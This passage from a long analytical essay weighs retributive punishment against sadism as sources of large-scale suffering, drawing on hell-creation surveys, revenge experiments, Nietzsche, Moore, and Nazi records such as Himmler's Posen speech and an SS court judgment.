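However, the players could only impose a fine whose size they couldn't choose. They had no way to make the selfish player suffer seriously, so the game can't show how many of them would have wanted to. A willingness to pay to hurt someone also isn't always a response to wrongdoing. In a game where the second player could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, people in six of the 14 non-student populations rejected offers more often as the offers rose above half the money. In two populations, around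 half the players or more rejected an offer of the entire sum.

The third player might also have wanted to teach the selfish one a lesson rather than give him what he deserved. To separate these motives, Kevin Carlsmith (2006) asked people to sentence an offender and let them choose what to find out about the case. They preferred information about what he deserved, such as how serious the harm was, to information about whether a sentence would deter others or whether he was likely to reoffend. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites this research to support the claim that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive.

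That is a modest claim, because someone who wants a burglar to get the eight months he deserves is also a retributivist. But Liberman (2013), in *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, found that undergraduates who endorsed retribution more strongly were also more supportive of torturing detainees. The link remained when he controlled for their political views, their concern for security and how effective they thought force was.

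Fewer people say they take revenge on their own behalf. In 2021, just over 12 per cent of people in the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running German survey, agreed that they do so after a serious wrong. *Vengeance* (Mocan, 2008) used data on more than 89,000 people in 53 countries and linked vengeful feelings to a country's income, education, armed conflicts and rule of law. People probably admit to revenge less often because it is embarrassing, while punishing a cheat is not. It would be odd if they really cared more about a stranger's loss than about their own. The respectability of punishing cheats may itself help a punisher find allies.

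### Who would create a hell?

Wanting someone to suffer without limit is far more extreme than fining a selfish stranger. To find out how many people want this, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their quality checks.

The participants rated three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first was that if there is no hell, people should make one "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

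Many people gave answers that didn't fit together, so the researchers used a three-part test. To pass it, a participant had to:

1. rate the statement at 5 or higher;
2. choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil or extremely immoral people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with options that started at "Not at all" and went through minutes, hours and eventually millions of years;
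3. say, using a slider, that at least 1 per cent of the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever.

| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Passed the test: US, UK, Pakistan | Passed the test: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
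| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

On the slider question, more than half of the participants answered that at least 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter of them put the figure at 7 per cent or more, which is nearly 600 million people.

The test is conservative in one way, because someone who wants Hitler and a few thousand others to burn forever would presumably leave the slider at zero and fail. To pass, a person must want endless suffering for a large number of people, whereas ordinary retribution limits both how long people suffer and how many do.

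Religion doesn't explain the results in any simple way. Most of the Chinese participants and most of the British ones were atheists or agnostics, yet China was in the higher group and the UK in the lower.

The wish to create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25. The researchers chose a sadism scale with no statements about people deserving to suffer, so that the two questionnaires wouldn't simply measure the same thing. The correlations with statements about fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for wanting society to uphold one's core beliefs "without exception", whether or not other people agree. The correlation was 0.32 for believing that some people, texts or traditions are always right and beyond doubt, and 0.26 for "I make my religion strong".

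A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation and one of 0.37 for about 14 per cent, so sadism alone explains little of the support for hell. Part of each correlation may also arise because some people tend to agree with any survey statement.

### Can the answers be trusted?

The most obvious objection to the survey is that many participants weren't paying attention. One reader said that something must have gone wrong, because in one table a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal pain. The researchers replied that the table included nearly everyone who had taken the survey, including those who answered carelessly. Among those who passed the survey's checks, a quarter of the Chinese participants put the figure at 10 per cent or more.

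Random clicking can't explain the main results. Someone clicking at random would have a three in seven chance of agreeing that hell should exist and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost certainly set the slider to 1 per cent or higher. They would therefore pass the test about 4 per cent of the time, whereas the actual rates for the hell statement were between 11 and 25 per cent.

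Someone who always picked the last option would pass the test every time. But the researchers also asked what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives, and they excluded anyone whose two percentages added up to more than 110, which would have ruled out anyone who dragged both sliders to the far end. They also report that the share of people who passed stayed much the same when they included people who had failed the attention checks.

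Attention checks wouldn't catch people who paid attention only to the general drift of the question. The researchers suggest that some may have read it as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and chosen the harshest answer available. In a stricter sample of 748 people, who were fluent in the language of the survey and had written thoughtful comments, the results were similar but somewhat less retributive, as one would expect if hasty answers were inflating the figures a little.

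The checks also create a problem, because they removed almost two-thirds of the participants. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent remained, and even their answers were inconsistent. Of that group, 51 per cent agreed that hell should exist, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent passed all three parts. Pakistanis were more than twice as likely as Americans to agree that hell should exist, but about equally likely to pass the full test. The comparison depends so much on the method that it is very weak evidence of which country is more punitive.

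The US and UK figures also come from one company's online panel and those for the other four countries from another's, so differences between countries may partly reflect differences between panels. In the US, where the researchers used both, 39 per cent of people on the first panel were atheists or agnostics, against about 14 per cent on the second. The second figure is much closer to those from representative surveys, though none of the samples is nationally representative.

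Translation may also have affected the answers, although the researchers used professional translators. In Buddhism and Hinduism, the closest thing to hell is a place where people stay only until they have worked off their bad karma. A Chinese participant might have had such a place in mind, but only if they overlooked the word "forever".

Some people may agree that hell should exist because the threat would make people behave, while hoping that nobody ever goes there. The researchers accept that this might explain part of the support for the first statement. Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for people who passed the whole test, since the slider question was about how many people *deserve* unbearable pain forever, not about deterrence.

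The last objection is that people can answer a survey without having to act on their answers. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of paralyzing Hitler, blinding and deafening him, and giving him an agonizing cancer, but insists that he would never want to act on it. If he had answered a survey in the wrong mood, he might have been counted among the people who would build a hell. The researchers share this worry and hope that most of the answers don't reflect real commitments.

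There is some evidence about less hypothetical punishments. Using polls on support for ideological violence, Althaus and colleagues estimate that between 500 million and a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of the world, are ideological fanatics. They include about 350 million Muslims, out of two billion worldwide, who support the death penalty for leaving Islam, according to surveys Pew Research published in 2013, and roughly 100 million African Christians who think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity can sometimes or often be justified. These estimates are rough, and someone can support an execution without wanting it to hurt. But many countries have had the death penalty for leaving Islam, so a person who endorses it is less likely to be treating the punishment as hypothetical.

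If only a tenth of the people who passed the hell test meant it, they would make up 1 or 2 per cent of the population, no more than the share with a consistently dark personality. But it would be unfair to discount only their answers, since most people who say they would like to make someone suffer never do it.

The wish to punish wrongdoers appears to be more common than sadism, whether the bar for both is low or high. With a low bar, two-thirds of people will pay to fine a selfish stranger, while about one in six say they would like to make somebody suffer. With a high bar, between one in nine and one in four want endless suffering for millions of people, while about one in thirty have a consistently dark personality. The measures are too different to give an exact ratio, but the argument is probably right that someone who punishes wrongdoers has more potential allies than a sadist does.

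### Sadists in power

The rarity of sadism would protect people less if sadists were unusually good at gaining power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, suggest that people with malevolent traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. They define malevolent traits as narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends).

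The best evidence on whether such traits are more common among people in power comes from the analysis that put psychopathy at 4.5 per cent in the general population and 12.9 per cent in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. But these figures measure psychopathy rather than sadism, and managing a business is very different from governing a country. Althaus and Baumann link the hunger for power mainly to narcissism and Machiavellianism. Wanting to be admired is an obvious reason to go into politics, whereas people who only want to hurt someone can do so without holding office.

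The evidence about rulers consists of individual cases. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again. Althaus and Baumann also attribute clearly elevated malevolent traits to Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several other dictators.

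Such a list supports only limited conclusions. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists look harder for cruelty in rulers who killed millions than in other rulers. They also accept that power tends to corrupt people, so some dictators may have become cruel only after they took over. In countries without the rule of law, politicians who hesitate to betray or murder their rivals are at a disadvantage, but this favours ruthless politicians whether or not they enjoy cruelty. To know whether sadists are overrepresented among rulers, someone would have to assess a fair sample of rulers, including obscure ones, before they came to power.

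Even so, the objection doesn't depend on sadism being common. If sadists were three times as common among rulers as in the population, most rulers still wouldn't be sadists. But a single sadistic dictator can do more harm than thousands of sadistic prison guards.

He may also have little trouble finding helpers, because people are bad at spotting people like him. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill thought this foolish but believed he could trust Stalin. *What is malevolence?* notes that people tend to get a worse impression of those with dark traits, but says that liking someone slightly less is probably not enough to keep him out of power.

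Althaus and Baumann think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individual leaders. They point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, so personality still matters. The two can also work together, because a sadistic ruler doesn't need to recruit other sadists if he can persuade ordinary people that his victims deserve to suffer.

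## Are sadism and moral punishment separate motives?

A sadistic ruler who persuades people that his victims deserve to suffer may also persuade himself. This is a problem for the argument, which needs the two motives to be distinguishable. If a guard who says he flogs prisoners because they deserve it secretly looks forward to the floggings, he may be a sadist using morality as an excuse, and his pleasure might fade for the same reasons as any other sadist's.

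In principle, we could separate the two motives by telling both guards that the man they are about to flog is innocent. The sadist would have as much reason to flog him as before, but the retributivist would no longer have any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew a related distinction between revenge, which involves pleasure in another person's suffering, and retribution, which involves either no particular emotion or pleasure at justice being done. But these two pleasures look the same from the outside, and the second guard may not know which of them he feels.

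### Nietzsche's creditor

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche thought that punishment was a form of cruelty from the start. In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), he asks why anyone believed that pain could compensate for an injury. Flogging a thief, for example, doesn't return what he stole.

Nietzsche claims that in early societies a debtor might pledge his own body, and if he failed to pay, the creditor could cut off an amount that seemed to match the debt. In place of money, the creditor got the pleasure of mistreating someone powerless, which Nietzsche calls "a claim on cruelty". Creditors of low rank enjoyed it most, because for once they could behave like masters. When the authorities took over punishment, the creditor could still enjoy watching.

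Nietzsche says a desire for revenge doesn't adequately explain punishment, because it leaves open why hurting someone is satisfying. He thinks people simply enjoy it, and points out that great royal weddings once included executions and torture. Modern people are ashamed of this pleasure, but he suspects they still crave it and have moved it into the imagination, under more respectable names.

He also explains why some punishers don't need to watch. People found unseen suffering hard to accept, he says, so they invented gods who saw everything and enjoyed watching it. If he is right, a retributivist who is content with an unseen punishment may still be imagining a spectator. That would make the contrast in premise 3, where only the sadist needs to perceive the suffering, less clear.

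Nietzsche admits that his account of why cruelty satisfies is "purely conjectural". Later in the same essay, he warns against confusing a practice's origin with its present purpose, because people keep putting old practices to new uses. Even if handshakes began as a check for weapons, people who shake hands today aren't looking for any. Likewise, courts could have descended from creditors who enjoyed cutting their debtors, even if today's judges don't enjoy punishing people.

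### Moore's reply

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose defence of retributivism many critics treat as the standard version, describes the emotions that might lie behind the wish to punish as a "witches' brew" that includes envy, cowardice and sadism. But he argues that a suspect emotion doesn't refute a judgement of desert, because a person can reach the same judgement without that emotion.

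To show this, he imagines committing a horrible violent crime. He hopes he would feel "guilty unto death" and would welcome punishment. Envy and spite towards the criminal can't explain that wish, since he is the criminal. He adds that it would be condescending to think he would deserve punishment for such a crime but other people wouldn't.

Moore is right that a bad motive doesn't make a belief false. An accountant who reports a colleague out of jealousy may be correct about the missing money. Moore's thought experiment is less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that Moore is only guessing how a guilty man would feel, and that guilt might be enough without punishment. Nietzsche would also deny that guilt is a cleaner emotion, because he regarded a bad conscience as a will to hurt oneself. But if even the wish to suffer for one's own crimes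 counts as cruelty, it's hard to imagine what evidence could count against his view.

Moore argues that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, while the argument about the guards is about what motivates people to punish. A prisoner might deserve to be whipped even if the guard does it for fun.

### The pleasure of the audience

In *The Pleasure of Punishment* (2021), the criminologist Magnus Hörnqvist studies what audiences get out of punishment in ancient Greek tragedy, medieval ideas of hell, early modern executions and the Western world since 1968. He thinks the pleasure is "far more ordinary than extraordinary" and has more to do with social standing than with pain, although he says people tend to associate the topic with sadism.

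In Hörnqvist's account, people want their community to accept and esteem them, and they are never quite sure that it does. Watching a wrongdoer suffer can relieve this unease, because it places the spectators among the respectable. Being part of a crowd that is asserting itself can also be exciting. Neither pleasure is strictly sadistic, since the spectators could feel it without caring how much the victim suffers, but neither is a matter of duty. Hörnqvist says the relief is temporary, so someone who punishes to get it would be sated for a while and then want more, much like the sadist in premise 1.

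The historical evidence can't settle what spectators at public executions enjoyed. A French diplomat reported that a crowd in Stockholm in 1635 burst out laughing when a condemned thief struggled against the ropes, but he had stood too far away to see and relied on his servants' account. Other witnesses looked down on the crowds or, like Charles Dickens, opposed public executions. Some executions were solemn, and at others people may have been laughing at the pain, celebrating justice, or enjoying a day off work.

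One of Hörnqvist's examples suggests that people can believe a punishment is deserved without enjoying it. In 1914, the father of the writer Albert Camus went eagerly to see his first execution. He left thinking that the guillotine was too mild for the crime, then went home and vomited.

### Choosing the violent prison

People may also hide how much they want someone to suffer. In *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity*, Fincher and Tetlock (2015) tested whether people find indirect ways to punish others more harshly than society allows, which they call covert retributivism.

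In their first study, 300 Americans played a judge who had to choose a prison for a man who had raped and tortured a seven-year-old girl. When the two prisons differed only in how violent they were, 82 per cent of participants chose the less violent one. Other participants chose between prisons that also differed in cost, security, reoffending and education. The researchers matched these features so that neither prison was better overall, and varied which one had the brutal beatings and occasional rapes. About 68 per cent chose the violent prison, whichever one it was. Only 5 per cent of those who chose it gave the violence as their main reason, and most cited cost or security, depending on which favoured the violent prison.

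Very weak hints of scrutiny changed the results. In another study, 69 per cent of students chose the violent prison under cover, but this fell to 42 per cent when the top of the survey showed part of a painting with eyes in it. That is a remarkably large effect for a picture, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

This fits Nietzsche's suspicion that respectable people hide their cruelty. But Fincher and Tetlock measured choices and stated reasons, not enjoyment, and a participant who wanted the man beaten may have thought he deserved it and felt no pleasure. Studies of mood and brain activity test more directly whether punishing feels good. In a follow-up survey, only about 8 per cent of people openly chose the violent prison, while 42 per cent accepted the same harm as an official punishment. This difference suggests that they wanted the punishment to be legitimate,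 since a sadist would have little reason to care whether a warder or another prisoner did the beating.

Two more studies come close to the test in which the guards are told that their prisoner is innocent. In the first, participants could add a severe beating to a rapist's sentence, either openly or covertly, by choosing a violent prison. They then learned that DNA evidence had cleared him, and sentenced a second man convicted of a similar crime. Of those who had openly chosen a beating for the first man, 90 per cent spared the second. They evidently cared about guilt, as retributivists should. Of those who had chosen the violent prison, only 42 per cent switched, about the same as the 37 per cent who switched away from the *non-violent* prison, so learning of the mistake seems to have had no clear effect on them.

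In the last study, some people were told instead that courts often let guilty people go. This did affect those who were choosing under cover. Of those who had picked the non-violent prison, 71 per cent switched to the violent one, while only 35 per cent of those who had picked the violent prison switched to the non-violent one. So their punishments got harsher when guilty people escaped but didn't get milder when innocent people suffered.

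Someone who wanted to hurt people and used his victims' guilt as an excuse would behave like this. Someone who had never admitted to himself that he chose the prison for its violence might also do so, because he would see nothing to correct. Fincher and Tetlock favour the second kind of explanation, in which people learn mainly the lessons that suit them.

Retribution can itself be a motive that people are embarrassed to admit. Carlsmith (2008), in *Torture's attraction is not information -- it's retribution*, argues from an experiment that people endorse torture more because they want retribution than because they expect torture to be useful. The Bush administration had defended harsh interrogation as a way to get vital information. A public reason may therefore hide a desire for deserved suffering, which may in turn hide a desire for suffering whether or not it is deserved.

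### Himmler and the SS court

Some leaders of the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the extermination camps, held that a man could kill thousands of people out of duty and take no pleasure in it. On 4 October 1943, its head, Heinrich Himmler, told senior officers in Posen (now Poznań, Poland) that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses side by side. In the translation published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, he praised them for having "stayed decent" through this, "except for cases of human weakness".

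Himmler compared the killing of the Jews to the purge of June 1934, when the SS had shot some of its own comrades. In *Heinrich Himmler's speech at Posen* (2015), he says that the shootings "made everybody shudder", yet each man knew he would do it again if ordered. In *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, he promises never to be "rough and heartless when it is not necessary". In the same passage, he says that if ten thousand Russian women collapse while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cares only whether the ditch gets finished.

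If these men really shuddered and kept killing, they had a motive that didn't depend on pleasure, because a man who kills for fun has no reason to continue when it makes him feel sick.

That motive wasn't clearly retribution, though. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* quotes a second speech, from two days later, in which Himmler says he couldn't kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge. His argument was about danger, since a baby can't deserve to die for something it might do in thirty years. The historian Jason Dawsey, who wrote the article, also denies that Himmler presented the killing solely as a matter of duty. Himmler compared Jews to germs and said the SS had acted out of love for its own people. What Bentham called "mere antipathy" may explain the killing as much as duty does.

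Himmler was also flattering his audience. A murderer would presumably rather hear that he has borne a terrible burden than that he has done something terrible, and the speech tied everyone in the room more closely to the crime. The speech is therefore poor evidence of what the killers felt, but better evidence of what Himmler expected them to be proud of, which was staying "decent" rather than enjoying themselves.

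Just over four months earlier, an SS court had made a similar distinction in the case of Max Täubner, an SS officer who had organized killings of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union without orders. The Holocaust History Project's *The Supreme SS and Police Court summarily states the Nazi policy* translates parts of the judgment, dated 24 May 1943. The judges refused to punish him for the killings themselves, because "the Jews have to be exterminated". They condemned him for letting his men behave "like a savage horde", for cruelty "unworthy of a German man and an SS-officer", and for taking photographs and showing them to his wife and friends.

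This is stronger evidence than the speech, because the judges were deciding a real case. They evidently thought that killing and cruelty could be separated, and that only cruelty was shameful. But they didn't require a killer to be free of passion. They excused Täubner for joining in the extermination on his own initiative, and in the same passage they named "real hatred of the Jews" as his driving motive.

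The judges also did not object to cruelty very consistently. A week later, the cases against his subordinates were dismissed on the ground that they had acted on his orders. One of them, Walter Müller, had torn small children from their mothers, held them up with his left hand and shot them with his right. The judges may have cared less about cruelty than about discipline and secrecy, and they warned that the photographs could endanger the Reich in the wrong hands.

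The two documents show that an organization can approve of mass killing while officially disapproving of cruelty, and so keep the help of men who would be ashamed to think of themselves as sadists. Neither document proves that the killers took no pleasure in killing. The judgment suggests that some did, or at least that they were far more brutal than their task required.

### Buhler's wider definition

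Buhler avoids separating the two motives by defining sadism more broadly. He counts any preference for more suffering for its own sake as sadism, even if it holds only under certain conditions, such as when the victim deserves to suffer. Someone who wants a criminal to suffer and considers that suffering fair is a sadist in this sense, even without taking pleasure in it. Buhler's examples of retributive sadism include revenge porn, trying to ruin an ex-partner's life and some nasty customer reviews.

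Buhler uses the same definition in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* to think about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any in history. The definition suits that purpose because the victims of a very powerful agent would be no better off if the agent took no pleasure in their suffering. He accepts that the two kinds may still be worth distinguishing psychologically.

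Under his definition, the second guard can be a sadist too. The claim that retribution could cause more suffering than sadism then becomes a comparison between two kinds of sadism, one that depends on pleasure and one that depends on a belief about what people deserve. The factual question of whether pleasure fades sooner than belief stays the same. But premise 2, that sadists are rare, becomes much less plausible, because everyone who sincerely wants to create a hell for evil people now counts as a sadist.

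The definition still excludes some people. Himmler professed indifference to the Russian women's suffering, which is different from wanting it. Spectators at a bullfight may enjoy the skill and not care about the bull. The definition also excludes some retributivists, because they believe that wrongdoers must be punished but deny that suffering is ever good in itself.

Suppose a prisoner has a nerve disorder and can't feel pain. A guard whose duty is to deliver forty lashes can deliver them and be satisfied. A guard who thinks the prisoner deserves to *suffer* will feel that justice hasn't been done, and may look for something that does hurt. Only the second guard is a sadist in Buhler's sense. But the narrower definition of sadism, based on pleasure, is more useful for the argument, which depends on what makes each kind of punisher stop.

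### Duty with pleasure

Many people who punish probably have both motives. In a passage quoted by Hörnqvist, Bentham says that without the pleasure of vengeance, "the machinery of the laws will no longer move". He considered this pleasure as innocent as any other, provided the punishment stayed within the law. Immanuel Kant worried more about the mixture, because he thought vengefulness turns a desire for justice into a passion for retaliation that is often violent "to the point of madness".

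A third guard in the prison might believe in the floggings and also enjoy them. His enjoyment leads him to volunteer for extra shifts and hit harder than the sentence requires. Since he also believes the floggings are right, he doesn't have to hide what he does from his colleagues or from himself, and he keeps going even when he stops enjoying it. Having both motives could make him more dangerous than either of the other guards.

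A sadist can also use a moral cause he doesn't believe in to justify his cruelty, for example by taking the second guard's job. Täubner told the court that his cruelty was retaliation for the pain the Jews had caused the German people. The judges rejected this as a justification, but he may have half believed it. The modest correlation between sadism and wanting to create hell could reflect sadists using moral causes this way, or people sincerely holding both attitudes.

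People may very easily find a moral cause for violence. The anthropologists Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue that most violence seems right to the people who commit it. According to The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous* (2015), they apply this claim to gang violence and even rape. If they are correct, a clear conscience is normal among violent people, and premise 5 doesn't distinguish retributivists from other violent people as sharply as the argument assumes. However, a man who says his violence was right may have come up with that justification afterwards.

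The prison governor could try to tell which kind of guard he has by pardoning a prisoner on the morning he is due to be flogged. The first guard would be disappointed, because he enjoys flogging, and might hit the prisoner anyway if nobody was looking. The second would untie him. The third would probably question whether the governor had read the prisoner's file properly, because he believes the prisoner deserves the flogging.

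## Does punishing satisfy the punisher?

Suppose the governor pardons nobody, and the second guard flogs his prisoner. The prisoner has now received what the guard thinks he deserved. If that was all the guard wanted, he should lose interest in this prisoner. The argument holds only if he doesn't, or if he loses interest so briefly that it makes little difference.

Most psychologists who have studied what happens to people after they punish have measured mood, which is only indirect evidence of whether someone wants to keep punishing. A punisher may feel worse and still have had enough, or feel better and want more, just as someone who feels fine after a handful of peanuts may take another.

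### Fining the free rider

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), had 48 students play an investment game for small sums of real money. In each round, four players could put money into a common pot. The experimenters added 40 per cent and divided the total equally among all four. Each dollar invested therefore returned 35 cents to every player, including the one who had invested it. A player earned the most by keeping her own money and sharing what the others put in, even though the group earned the most when everyone invested.

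The other three players were really a computer program. One of them, always a woman, sent everybody a message urging them to cooperate, put in 50 cents, and then never cooperated again. After eight rounds she had made $5.59, while the students had made $2.51 on average.

The researchers then let one group of students fine her anonymously. Every 5 cents they spent cost her 15 cents, and 14 of the 15 students in this group chose to fine her. A second group answered questions about their mood without ever hearing about fines. A third group only imagined having the chance to fine her and predicted how they would feel. The researchers excluded three students who had been free riders themselves, which left 15 in each group.

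They later repeated the experiment with 75 students and added people who saw another player fine the free rider $1.65. All ratings below run from 1 to 7, and higher mood scores mean better moods.

| Group | Mood, first experiment | Mood, repeat | Thinking about the free rider ten minutes later, first experiment | Thinking about her ten minutes later, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could fine her | 3.52 | 3.74 | 4.33 | 4.20 |
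| Saw someone else fine her | – | 4.33 | – | 3.57 |
| Never heard about fines | 4.79 | 4.58 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Imagined fining her | 4.53 | 4.43 | – | 2.82 |

The students who could punish felt worse than those who couldn't, and worse than other students predicted they would. Carlsmith and colleagues think this is partly because punishing kept them thinking about the free rider. Just after the first game, both groups were thinking about her a lot. Ten minutes later, after writing about a typical day, the students who hadn't punished her had mostly moved on. They may have decided that the game and the few dollars didn't matter, which is harder to believe after paying to punish someone.

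The punishers didn't realize that punishing had made them feel worse. In the first experiment, every one of them thought they would have felt even worse without the chance to fine her.

Students who saw someone else fine the free rider were in a better mood than those who could impose the fine themselves. This supports the part of premise 3 about delegation, since a retributivist who leaves punishment to others may avoid the bad mood that comes with doing it himself. But the students who only watched were in about the same mood as those who never heard about fines, so they don't seem to have enjoyed seeing the free rider punished very much.

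In both experiments, the difference in mood between those who could punish and those who never heard about fines was large, at more than one standard deviation, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 15 students. The punishers had also spent their own money, which the witnesses hadn't. And the students in the comparison group didn't know punishment was possible, whereas a mother whose daughter's killer goes free knows what she has been denied. Hearing about fines probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the witnesses heard about them too.

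### A brief pleasure

Other researchers have found signs that revenge is enjoyable. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes a study by Dominique de Quervain and colleagues (2004), who scanned people's brains during a money-exchange game. The dorsal striatum, a region closely linked to pleasure, became active when people decided to punish another player for breaking a social norm. But Carlsmith and colleagues point out that these scans covered the minute before the decision. The players may have expected pleasure that they never felt, like the students who predicted that fining the free rider would feel better than it did.

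In *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter*, Andreas Eder and colleagues looked for pleasure that people might not report. As Warren (2021) describes in *Revenge is sweet*, participants played a reaction-time game against two fictitious players, one of whom kept blasting them with noise. In a separate task, they could punish either player, and on some trials the computer secretly chose for them. After each trial they rated a Chinese character as pleasant or unpleasant, on the theory that their mood would affect the rating.

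Participants who had sought revenge during the game gave more pleasant ratings after punishing the player who had picked on them than after punishing the other player. But in a second experiment, ratings were most pleasant when nobody was punished. This result agrees with the free-rider experiments and doesn't rely on people describing their own moods, although psychologists disagree about what such ratings measure.

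Eadeh, Peak and Lambert studied revenge on behalf of a whole country. They ran three experiments with about 200 people in each, according to WashU's *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms*. Americans read either an account of the killing of Osama bin Laden or something emotionally neutral. Those who read about bin Laden were in a worse mood afterwards, but when they wrote about the killing itself, they expressed positive and negative feelings. Eadeh thinks people like revenge because it punishes the offender and dislike it because it reminds them of what he did.

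This only weakly supports the free-rider result, because the participants hadn't punished anyone, and an account of bin Laden's death would probably have reminded Americans of the September 11 attacks even if he had died of natural causes.

Some people may feel bad after taking revenge because they think it's wrong to enjoy it. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?*, told 986 Polish students about someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. The students condemned the character more when taking revenge felt good than when it felt bad. But in a second experiment, people who imagined visibly enjoying the thought of revenge on a colleague didn't expect others to think them less moral. If people don't expect disapproval for enjoying revenge, fear of disapproval can't explain much of why they feel bad after taking it.

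*Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026) reviews studies in which revenge gave people short-term relief. It seems likely that many people get a brief lift from punishing someone who wronged them, but would often have felt better letting the matter go.

### Would a bad mood make anyone stop?

If the guard flogs people to feel better, he might stop once he finds that it doesn't work, but he may not notice. Carlsmith and colleagues wonder why people haven't learned from experience that revenge can make them feel worse, since most have retaliated against, say, a rude driver. One possibility they suggest is that people generalize from times they enjoyed seeing somebody get his comeuppance.

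It also assumes that he punishes to improve his mood. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who believed in venting their anger were more aggressive towards someone who had angered them. The difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood, so the extra aggression seems to have been an attempt to feel better. But In-Mind reports that Mario Gollwitzer and Brad Bushman found that people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected to feel better. So the hope of feeling better may explain why some people punish more harshly, but it doesn't seem to be the only reason people punish.

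Carlsmith and colleagues didn't measure whether the students wanted to punish the free rider again. Their closest measure was how "vengeful" the students felt. In the first experiment, this feeling differed more between the groups than any other they asked about, with punishers scoring about two points higher on the seven-point scale. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fining the free rider had satisfied them.

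But perhaps the fine hadn't settled the matter because it was too small. The average punisher spent 51 cents, which cost the free rider $1.53. The free rider still had about $4, twice as much as the punisher. A typical student would have had to spend about three times as much to end up level with her. A larger fine that cost less to impose might have satisfied a student who still felt vengeful.

Students who imposed larger fines tended to be in a worse mood, which counts against this explanation. But with only 15 people, that could easily be chance, and the students who were angriest to begin with probably imposed the largest fines. The researchers could have learned more by offering everyone a second chance to fine her, preferably for free.

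### Hitting something else

Many people think of anger as pressure that has to be released. The theory of *catharsis* holds that acting aggressively releases this pressure and makes further aggression less likely. If the theory were right, the prisoner would be safer after the guard took out his anger on a sack of flour.

In an experiment by Bushman that Carlsmith and colleagues describe, a fellow student angered participants by insulting their essays. Some participants then hit a punching bag. Hitting the bag made them more aggressive when they later had the chance to blast the student with noise. Those who thought of the bag as the student, for example by picturing his face on it, were the most aggressive.

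Fantasies don't seem to help either. Twardawski, Angerl and Lobbestael (2024), in *The effect of aggressive fantasizing on aggressive inclinations*, recruited 245 people who had been treated very unfairly in the previous two years and were still distressed about it. Half imagined confronting the wrongdoer aggressively, and half imagined a confrontation without aggression. The first group then reported stronger aggressive inclinations than the second. Since everyone imagined a confrontation, it isn't clear how much the aggressive fantasies raised these inclinations and how much the calmer ones lowered them.

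These experiments are good evidence against the boiler theory, but they provide little evidence about completion. Hitting a punching bag doesn't harm the person who wrote the insult, so if the participants wanted him to suffer, they still had the same reason to blast him with noise.

*On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, an In-Mind article by researchers in the field, argues that when people have a goal of harming someone, their aggressive thoughts stay active until they reach the goal and then fade. In the researchers' experiments, people who had reached their goal had fewer aggressive thoughts and behaved less aggressively than those who hadn't. People who had reached it peacefully behaved even less aggressively. Many of these experiments involved only imaginary aggression, so they are better evidence of how a goal can end than of whether real revenge ends it.

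The same authors accept that revenge often makes people feel worse. On their account, the guard could go home in a bad mood but have no further wish to flog the man.

### An offender who is in pain, or sorry

Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer (2020), in *What stops revenge taking?*, measured the next punishment directly. They suggest that an avenger has a certain amount of harm in mind, watches the offender for signs of it, and stops when he sees enough.

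To test this, they ran four experiments with 191 people in total, again using a reaction-time game with noise blasts. In the key rounds, a fictitious opponent won three times and gave the participant loud blasts. The participant then won twice. After the first win, the participant saw a video of the opponent reacting to the blast with pain, sadness, anger or calm. The researchers recorded whether the participant then made the second blast louder or quieter than the first.

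Pained faces had the clearest effect. In the first experiment, participants who saw one reduced the next blast by half a level more, on a five-level scale, than those who saw a calm face. Sad and angry faces made no clear difference compared with calm ones.

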